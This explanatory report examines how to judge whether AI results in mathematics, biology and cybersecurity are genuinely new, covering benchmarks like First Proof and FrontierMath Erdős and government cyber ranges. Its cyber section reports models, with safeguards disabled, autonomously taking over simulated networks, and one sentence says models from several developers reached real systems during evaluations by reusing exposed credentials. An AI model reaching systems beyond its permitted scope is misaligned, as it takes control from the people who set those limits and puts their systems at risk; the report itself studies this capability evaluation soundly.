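Equal-cost comparisons give both sides the same scorer and instructions, so they can't measure the contribution of the person who wrote the scorer and instructions. Gideoni and colleagues tested that contribution on a problem about how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can be confined. The previous best bound was 0.3523, where lower is better, and AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tested reached 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions and make the calculation more stable. With the same $20 budget, both baselines and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482. Rewriting the problem improved the bound about twenty times as much as the earlier search had.

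Advice can matter as much as the scorer. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets in a finite plane of *q*² points. A set is Nikodym if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. At first, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, which mathematicians already knew, but gave it no method. It then found such sets. They also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem was using it.

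Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem for AlphaEvolve, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions. People also contribute between runs. FunSearch first improved a bound on the growth of cap sets from the previous record of 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read one of its programs and noticed that it treated certain coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the next search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202 and accounted for most of the total gain.

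### Why a better score does not settle novelty

These comparisons show how much the search procedure adds to the model's sampling, but not whether the resulting program contains a new idea. If plain sampling does equally well, the model can produce a good program without evolutionary search, though that program might be a textbook method, a recombination or something nobody had written. If evolutionary search does better, it may only have adjusted numbers in a familiar program.

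In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) looked for that kind of adjustment by tracing 121 runs edit by edit. Tuning numerical settings was the most common type of edit. They also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs, kept their structure fixed and tuned the numbers with a standard optimiser. In 13 of 15 cases this matched or beat the run's final result, so ordinary tuning could have replaced much of the later search. Their method can show that a program's structure changed, but not whether the new structure is already in the literature.

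An answer that beats every recorded score must be new if the records are complete, but the method behind it may be old. AlphaEvolve found a slightly improved construction for a four-dimensional problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. Georgiev and colleagues compared it with earlier work and found that most of it matched a published construction exactly. They had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, though the model may have learned from it in training. More generally, they concluded that the system excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find.

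These comparisons depend on having a scorer. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments, and evolutionary search works best when the scorer can reward partial progress. Scoring partial progress can be hard even in mathematics. In the unit distance problem, the advantage that Alon and colleagues proved is so slight that counting unit-distance pairs among a few thousand points would probably not have revealed it.

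## Tests whose answers are not in the training data

A system that beats a record may still have learned the winning method in training. Researchers can reduce that risk by choosing questions whose answers can't be in the training data. Some use unpublished results, some use a model trained only on text from before a certain date and ask about a later discovery, and others pose unsolved problems.

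| Design | What it rules out | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished answers | Copying the finished answer | The model adapts a published answer to a similar question |
| Past cut-off date | Copying from anything written later | Later knowledge gets in through misdated texts or the wording of the question |
| Open problems | Copying a known solution | The model repeats a forgotten proof, or finds a small step that people missed |

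A model could also pass any of these tests by trying standard methods until one worked.

### Problems solved but not published

In early 2026, a group of mathematicians started First Proof, a series of tests that use problems from mathematicians' own research. Each problem has a short proof that its authors have not published or posted online. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced the series, explains that the tests cover only the last stage of research, after someone has chosen the question and the framework for answering it.

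For the first round, in February, the organisers published ten problems, let anyone try them for a week and then released the solutions. They did not grade the answers or check how much human help the systems had received. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that, for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts. A correct proof from that round is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do alone.

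The organisers ran the second round themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Contributors supplied proofs of at most eight pages, kept them away from AI services that store data, and wrote down beforehand what they thought was new in their argument. The organisers then had the contributors try the problems on several leading models, with a limit of 30 minutes. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final set, so that set was probably harder for AI than a random sample of research problems.

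Four systems took part: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from university teams. After receiving the problems, each had 24 hours and no human help. The systems had no access to the finished answers but could fetch related papers from the internet.

Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions, with two or three reading each one, and did not know which system had written it. They gave most weight to correctness, but also assessed whether a solution contained new ideas or used standard techniques. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

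The details of these solutions reveal more about novelty than the pass rate does. One problem came from Richard Schwartz, who had published a proof that a smooth Möbius band, a strip of paper joined with a half-twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he asked a similar question about a different class of surfaces, so that a system could not simply cite his theorem. His answer to the new question was unpublished, but its main idea was already in print. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his published proof, and two even reused his labels without crediting him. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his paper could solve the problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years.

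Another problem, in probability, involves tossing biased coins that each land heads with probability *p* and have weights that add up to 1. The task is to find the values of *p* for which the total weight of the heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*. The contributors' main idea was to connect this to a known conjecture about sums of numbers, which let them prove the inequality for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, missed the connection but proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k*, where *k* is any positive whole number, and for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6. The second family appears to be new, and the referees judged the mathematics correct and novel. A grader who looked only for the contributors' idea could have missed the new result.

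One system also solved a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation. Its approach differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. The contributors had spent four to five weeks on that problem.

The systems generally did best on problems that resembled published results. According to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the round, organiser Lauren Williams suspects that the unsolved problems were further from the literature rather than harder. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said that on some of these problems the AI never found a key idea in the human proof, while on others it had a sound approach but couldn't complete the details.

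In October 2026, the organisers ran a third round with ten new problems, whose proofs were at most 12 pages long. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives the number of problems that each system passed:

| System | Models it used | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
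| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

MerLean passed fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, so a harness doesn't always improve its model. Solutions could pass with minor errors, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling these counts with the second round's counts because the problems and the scoring changed. This time the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution, but not novelty separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). They found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions (First Proof, 2026). Proper citations help a reader see which ideas came from earlier work, but the quality of a proof's citations doesn't show whether the proof is routine or original.

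Each set of problems can serve this purpose only briefly. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems from the second round with its web search switched off. The solutions were already public by then, so they may have been in its model's training data.

### An unpublished result in bacterial genetics

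A well-known test in biology used a discovery by José Penadés's laboratory at Imperial College London. The laboratory studies stretches of bacterial DNA called cf-PICIs, which travel between bacteria inside virus-like particles. cf-PICIs make the heads of these particles but not the tails, and the tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter. The team wanted to know why the same cf-PICIs appear in many bacterial species. They found that cf-PICIs take tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different hosts.

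Before publishing this explanation, the researchers put the question to AI co-scientist, a Google system in which AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) reports that the system produced the same explanation in two days. The laboratory had worked on the subject for about a decade, but that included the experiments that established the answer, whereas the system supplied only a hypothesis.

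Much of the answer was already in print. The title of a 2023 paper from the laboratory said that these elements steal virus tails to spread, and that paper was among the system's inputs. The remaining step was to realise that the elements could also use tails from viruses that infect other species. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

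This makes the result a recombination, perhaps one that took only a small inference. To find out how small, researchers could give the same papers and question to biologists who had not heard of the discovery and ask them to rank their best guesses. If most ranked the right answer first, the system would have matched an ordinary expert's inference. A fair test would also need many unpublished discoveries, chosen before anyone knew which ones the system would get right.

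### Reading cut off at a past date

Unpublished discoveries are scarce, but a researcher can train a model only on texts written before a certain date and test whether it can arrive at any of the many discoveries made since. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

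Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) did a smaller version of this in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. They trained a simple model on abstracts of scientific papers, so that words used in similar contexts received similar lists of numbers. They looked for materials whose numbers resembled those of the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. They repeated this with abstracts up to different cut-off years, each time choosing 50 materials that no abstract had yet linked to the property.

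Over the next five years, these materials were about eight times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be studied as thermoelectrics. The ratio was about three when the comparison included only materials with a band gap, an electronic property that useful thermoelectrics usually have. The model therefore had some predictive power beyond recognising the right class of material. But it predicted what scientists would study, which depends on fashion as well as on which materials work.

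The same test is harder with large language models. Researchers must train a new model for each cut-off date, and the further back they go, the less text they have. A model trained on the writing of 1911 might fail to find relativity because it had too little text to learn to reason well. Taking a current model and limiting only the papers it can look up is much cheaper, but the model may have learned about later discoveries in training.

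The question can also give away part of the answer, because the person who writes it usually knows the answer. Asking a model trained on texts up to 1911 whether matter might curve space and time would give it the central idea of general relativity. A date filter can't detect such a hint, and even an ordinary instruction can contain one. Schwartz's problem was to prove that √3 was the limit, so the systems did not have to find the number. Another First Proof problem was to determine whether a certain mathematical structure exists. It does, but the Princeton system tried to prove that it doesn't. An instruction to prove that it exists would have prevented this mistake.

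Technical terms in a question can also point to the right source. Referees noticed that the wording of the same problem overlapped with the title of an earlier paper by Dan Turetsky, whose technique was similar to the one in two of the AI solutions. As a precaution, someone who has read only the earlier literature could write the question. Researchers could also ask the question in neutral and leading forms and measure how much the hint improves the score.

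### Open problems with computer-checked proofs

Nobody can hint at the solution to an open problem, because nobody knows it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore uses 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős problems, chose ones he considered especially difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal.

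The benchmark is a response to five faults in how developers announce mathematical results. Terence Tao identified the first four. Developers publicise successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate. They often leave out the cost. They seldom publish the prompts, which may contain human ideas. It is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth fault, that different models seldom attempt the same problems.

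Adamczewski and Bloom gave every model the same 68 conjectures, with one attempt at each, a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and no human help. The models had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Because either outcome counted, a model could not tell from the wording whether a conjecture was true.

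GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. GPT-6 Astra solved the same two conjectures every time the researchers repeated the test, succeeding in all ten attempts including the original run, each for less than $300. The other models failed at both, so GPT-6 Astra was probably better at these problems. The original run alone would not have shown this, because two successes against zero could easily be luck.

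Adamczewski and Bloom compare their benchmark with several other collections of open problems:

| Collection | Size | What counts as a solution | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 conjectures | A proof or disproof in Lean | Misses sound arguments that the model can't put into Lean |
| HorizonMath | 101 problems | A formula or object that passes a computer check | A formula can match the numbers without anyone having proved it |
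| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 problems | An object that passes a check written for that problem | An estimated 10–40% have no solution of the required form |
| OEIS Open | 492 conjectures about number sequences | A resolution checked in Lean | The conjectures may not matter much to mathematicians |
| Google DeepMind's formal proof search | 353 statements from Erdős problems | A resolution checked in Lean | The set depended on which statements people had already translated into Lean |

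The Google DeepMind search resolved nine of its 353 statements, or about 2.5%. The nine came from seven Erdős problems, because some problems had several parts or variants, and only four of the seven were unambiguously solved. The 2.5% rate is close to GPT-6 Astra's, but the problems are not comparable. Bloom has criticised using the website's whole list as a benchmark because many of the problems are obscure and can be solved with small changes to well-known techniques.

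Bloom's selection reduces that risk but can't eliminate it. Some other Erdős problems listed as open turned out to have published solutions. A forgotten proof is less likely for the famous conjectures on his list, because many mathematicians have searched for one.

### Why the score was only 3%

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Tier 4 also has research-level questions, but the people who set them know the answers. A model only has to give the right answer, which a program can check, and doesn't have to prove it. The gap between 97.6% and 3% therefore reflects several differences and doesn't measure how often the model has new ideas.

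One possible explanation is that $300 is too little for a hard conjecture. The researchers tested this by accident. GPT-6 Astra had no published price at the time, so they metered its spending at an older model's rates, which were about half as high. The attempts that ran out of money had actually spent $545 to $572. The extra money produced one more solution, which cost $405, but the researchers excluded it from the score.

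They also made further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all attempts, GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. It tried 56 of the remaining 63 between two and five times each, and all 172 attempts failed. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each one's chance of success was probably below 2%. A somewhat larger budget would therefore find a few more solutions but is unlikely to raise the score much. The attempts don't show what thousands of agents working together could do.

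The third round of First Proof is also evidence that money is not the main explanation. GPT-6 Astra passed seven of the ten problems at a total cost of $36, or $3.60 per problem. Its budget for each Erdős conjecture was far larger, but it nearly always failed on those.

The requirement to write proofs in Lean may explain part of the difference, however, since First Proof accepted ordinary written proofs. A model can find a sound argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. If the argument relies on a standard theorem that Lean's library lacks, the model must prove that theorem first. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. They do not report how many failed attempts contained a correct informal proof, which experts could find out by reading the logs.

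A large release of results by OpenAI in October 2026, analysed in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), gives a rough idea of how much this matters. OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372, or 9%. Of the 372, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, or about 4% of the problems posed. If the other results were simply harder to put into Lean, a benchmark that required Lean would have missed more than half of the successes. But OpenAI chose different problems from Bloom's, and some of its results settle only special cases.

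The remaining explanation is that the model lacks the necessary ideas. This fits the repeated failures on the same conjectures and Schmitt's account of some of the unsolved First Proof problems. But a failed attempt looks much the same whether the model never had the idea or had it and couldn't work out the details. The evidence makes a small budget the least likely of the three explanations, but it doesn't yet show whether the failures come from a lack of ideas or from the burden of writing formal proofs.

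Whatever the cause, the 3% is not a limit on what AI can do with open problems. The October release included the first proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros in a strip of fixed width. It also settled whether any algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. OpenAI used an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on each result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. The zeta result came from a separate procedure and probably cost much more. A month before the release, about 10,000 agents had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem.

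The October release is a partial improvement by Adamczewski and Bloom's standards. OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried and how much computing time its successes took. But it published the prompts for only ten of the results, so nobody outside the company can check whether human ideas guided the model on the rest.

### New results from familiar ideas

Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a solution to a famous open problem may contain no significant new idea. It may arrange known techniques in a new way, or make a small, previously overlooked change to an existing method.

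GPT-6 Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture shows why this is hard to judge. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines must contain every tree with *k* points.

The proof counts one set of things in two ways. Put the *n* points in any order and choose a later point that is joined to the first one. If the graph has *m* lines, the number of ways to do this is

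2*m*(*n* − 1)!

because there are 2*m* ways to choose the two joined points in order, *n* − 1 positions for the second of them, and (*n* − 2)! arrangements of the rest. The model then showed, by building up the tree step by step, that the same number is at most

C(T) + (*k* − 2)*n*!

where C(T) counts the cases in which the points up to the chosen one contain a copy of the tree, rooted at the first point. If the graph contains no copy at all, C(T) is zero. Then 2*m*(*n* − 1)! is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!, and dividing both sides by 2(*n* − 1)! shows that *m* is at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A graph with more lines than that must therefore contain the tree.

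Counting the same set in two ways and building up a result step by step are both standard techniques. The new part is the choice of what to count, which gives a "surprisingly short and elegant" proof, in Bloom's words, of a conjecture that had been open for over sixty years. Mathematicians might disagree about whether that choice is a significant new idea or a clever use of old tools, and Lean can't settle this because it only checks that the proof is correct.

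GPT-6 Astra proved another of the conjectures, about the prime factors of sums, four times, using what appear to be three distinct arguments. All three are elementary and reasonably short. A problem with several short proofs may have stayed open because nobody had tried the right combination of known methods, but that is only a guess until specialists have compared the proofs with earlier work. The count of three is itself based on a first, superficial look by Adamczewski and Bloom. Bloom considers a different proof the most difficult of the five solutions. It concerns how many lines a graph can have before it must contain a given smaller graph. He expects mathematicians to need some time to understand it properly and work out how it relates to earlier research on the question.

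## Cyber tests that separate known techniques from original research

Researchers who test a model's hacking ability have some control over how original the model must be, because they build the target. They can leave a familiar weakness in a practice network, so that a model can get in with a known technique, or remove every weakness they can think of, so that it has to find something they missed.

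### Known flaws, variants and new types

Suppose a manufacturer has announced that one of its electronic door locks opens with a leftover factory code, but a hotel still uses that lock. A thief who reads the announcement and types in the code is using a publicly known flaw.

Another thief examines a lock from a different company and finds that it also has a leftover factory code. Nobody knew this lock had the flaw, but it is a known type of flaw, so the discovery is a variant. Now suppose someone notices that a lock's motor sounds slightly different for each digit and works out the code by listening. If nobody had thought of attacking a lock through its sound, this is a new type of attack, and every manufacturer has to reconsider its designs.

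Using a published flaw requires only retrieval. Finding a variant is usually a search with known methods, though it may take a lot of skill. Security researchers call a flaw a "zero-day" if the software's maker doesn't know about it and so has had no time to fix it. The second factory code and the listening attack would both qualify, so finding a zero-day shows that the particular flaw was unknown, but not that this type of flaw was.

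Attackers also chain weaknesses together, which can turn familiar steps into a new attack. In one experiment by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests frontier models, a model found a configuration mistake that an attacker could exploit only by chaining five independent steps. A checklist of known flaws would not have revealed this recombination, and the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it too. They could follow the path but found it unintuitive. Using the model cost less than £150.

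### What a planted route tests

The institute also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps and recover when one fails. In the earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak route for the model to find, which guarantees that the range is solvable and lets them measure how far each model gets. But designers can plant only weaknesses they already know about, so a model can finish such a range by finding and connecting known techniques.

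One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges a month later.

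An agent may also fail on a range only because its computing budget was too small. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a corporate range and an industrial one. Each doubling of the computing budget improved performance by about the same amount, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

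### A network with no planted route

The institute built its next range, Zero Energy, to test whether a model could find its own way into a network. The range simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through threat modelling and a security design review, and contained "no intentionally planted route to compromise". The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

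Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models received only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research. The table compares the outcome, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, with its earlier results.

| Reported | Model | Range | Planted route | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Yes | 3 of 10 |
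| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Yes | None |
| May | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Yes | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Yes | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. News reports often gave the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. Some also compared that time with the five months the institute spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass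 it.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of reliability on this network, although the true success rate could be as low as about 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence, because the institute accepts that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the researchers disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. The network had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders, which means the result can't show whether the models could avoid detection. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services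 or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

A misconfigured router gave the models a further advantage. They had no login credentials, but they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The institute treats this as equivalent to having a foothold inside the network. The runs are good evidence that the models can get from a foothold to full control of a target, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the evaluation.

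These differences complicate the comparison with April's results. The models and the network both changed, and the institute can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is. It also hasn't published a run of any Anthropic model on the new range. A larger token budget doesn't seem to explain the improvement, though, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million the institute allowed Mythos Preview in April.

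Nor did the institute measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That would take a randomised trial like RAND's.

### How original the research was

The institute describes both Astra models' work as "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

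The test design supports this description. The models had no internet access during a run, so they couldn't look anything up, and the experts who reviewed the network had not intended to leave a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same goal and made no progress, which suggests that trying the standard attacks it knew wasn't enough.

The earlier ranges had planted routes, so a model could complete them without doing original research. The institute takes the change in behaviour as a sign of stronger problem-solving, and it may be, but the new range could explain part of the change. Running the Astra models on The Last Ones would help separate the two explanations. If they followed the planted route there, their different behaviour on the new range would be due to the range itself.

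A network with no planted route can still contain a familiar weakness, since designers make mistakes such as the router error. Zorz reports that the systems had only the security updates from before September 2026, and the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Some of the network's flaws could therefore have been public by the time of the test. A model that found one of these without having read about it would have rediscovered a known flaw.

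In Boden's terms, the institute's account suggests that the methods were new to the models, but not that they were new to history. Historical novelty is especially hard to check in security because the published record is unusually incomplete. Criminals and intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep their best methods secret. Publishing the models' methods in full would let more specialists check them but would also help attackers, so the check may have to happen in private.

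### AI-found flaws in real software

Real software has no planted route either, and its maintainers can confirm whether a reported flaw exists. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* describes Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing it publicly. These organisations included major technology and financial companies, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

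The number of fixes has since risen sharply. In November 2026, NCSC head Richard Horne said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The same month, Geller (2026) reported new flaws in internet-connected devices in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*.

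These totals don't show how many of the flaws AI found or how many were variants of known types. A thousand patches could include many for flaws that people found without AI. Maintainers normally confirm that a flaw is real before they patch it, which is a better check than a developer's own count of its model's findings. But they can fix a flaw without deciding whether it is of a new type.

Maintainers could estimate the share of variants by recording who found each flaw and comparing the flaw with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of flaw types. Even this estimate would probably be too high, because many of the catalogue's categories are broad enough to include a new attack. For example, the listening attack on the hotel lock could go under "leaks information".

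Horne judged that the risk had grown because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The developers' own accidents follow a similar pattern. During security evaluations over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

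This is consistent with the Zero Energy result. Attackers, like models, have little need to invent a technique when an old one works, and the NCSC says many of these attackers use cheap open models. Real attacks are therefore better evidence of how many organisations neglect basic security than of the most a model can do.

Evaluators can also set models to look for unknown flaws in real products. The security company Irregular does this in a set of tests called FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

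| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three grades. Either there were too few challenges to rank the grades reliably, or different things make a challenge hard for a person and for a model. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. However, the grades measure difficulty, and a very difficult challenge might need only a variant of a known flaw.

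### Memory and general skill

As in mathematics, testers can limit the role of memory by choosing software flaws too recent to be in a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit software flaws. When OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, the model scored 39.0%.

Memory may explain some of that drop, but the new flaws may also be harder, since OpenAI rebuilt the test because the old version had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between models. A fair comparison would match old and new flaws for difficulty, perhaps by how long they take human experts who have seen neither set.

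Xint, a company that sells software for finding flaws, tested seven publicly available models on the same critical flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that models could not find the flaw in May 2026, but that finding it cost $43 in July and about $4 in September. Xint says the flaw was not in the models' training data, so memory of it can't explain the improvement, but the models could have learned from earlier flaws of the same type. Xint also knew that the code contained a flaw. An attacker would have to pay for searches of sound code as well, so each discovery would cost more.

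The Chinese developer Moonshot instead tried to limit misuse by removing cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

The model lost about a tenth of its score, but its failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. It still scored 48 points more than its predecessor. This suggests that the skill the test required came mostly from general programming and reasoning ability, and less from specialised knowledge.

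One comparison can't settle the question, partly because a filter never removes everything. Bug reports, software updates and advice to defenders all describe how programs fail, so the filtered model may have kept much of the relevant knowledge. If so, 81% overstates what general skill can do alone. The figure could also be too low, because text about attacks may teach a model to look for hidden assumptions in code, and removing that text could weaken this general skill as well as the model's memory.

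The predecessor is a poor baseline for general skill because it probably differed from K3.1 Pro in much more than its training text. The result also comes from a single test. If that test mostly used familiar types of flaw, it can't show what the removed material contributes to original research.

A better experiment would train several copies of a model on the full data, several on the data minus the attack material, and several on the data minus an equal amount of randomly chosen text. Researchers would then test all of them on published flaws, on unpublished variants and on a hardened network like Zero Energy. If removing the attack material lowered scores only on the published flaws, the model had mainly been recalling answers from it. A similar drop on all three tests would suggest that the material had taught the model how to look for flaws.

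## Checking AI solutions to Erdős problems against the literature

The record of known techniques in security is incomplete partly because attackers keep secrets. Mathematicians publish most of what they think worth proving, but a published proof can still be very hard to find. This difficulty became clear when people ran AI systems on hundreds of Paul Erdős's conjectures and then had to work out which of the answers were already in the literature.

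### What "open" means on the website

Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems in early 2023 for his own use. Erdős had scattered them through more than 1,500 papers and many letters, and it was hard to track which ones were solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts that Bloom put a couple of hundred on a website and kept adding more, often having to decide what an ambiguous question meant. In August 2025 he let visitors comment on each problem, which attracted professional mathematicians, students and hobbyists. By the end of October, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open.

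In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) quote a working definition in which "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and failed to find it. Such a search can easily miss a solution, since the person who solved the problem may not have known that Erdős asked it. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. The answer to problem 333 follows from a theorem that Erdős himself published with Donald Newman in 1977, before he asked the question.

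### Finding a proof and announcing a solution

After using ChatGPT to find the lost solution to problem 339 in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and they looked for more. In all, they found published solutions to ten problems marked open, and partial results on ten others. OpenAI staff first announced the ten as problems GPT-5 had solved, which suggested that the model had proved them. The November paper describes them more accurately as "locating previously published solutions".

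The finds were useful in themselves, because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already settled. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" status since that October, mostly by searching the literature.

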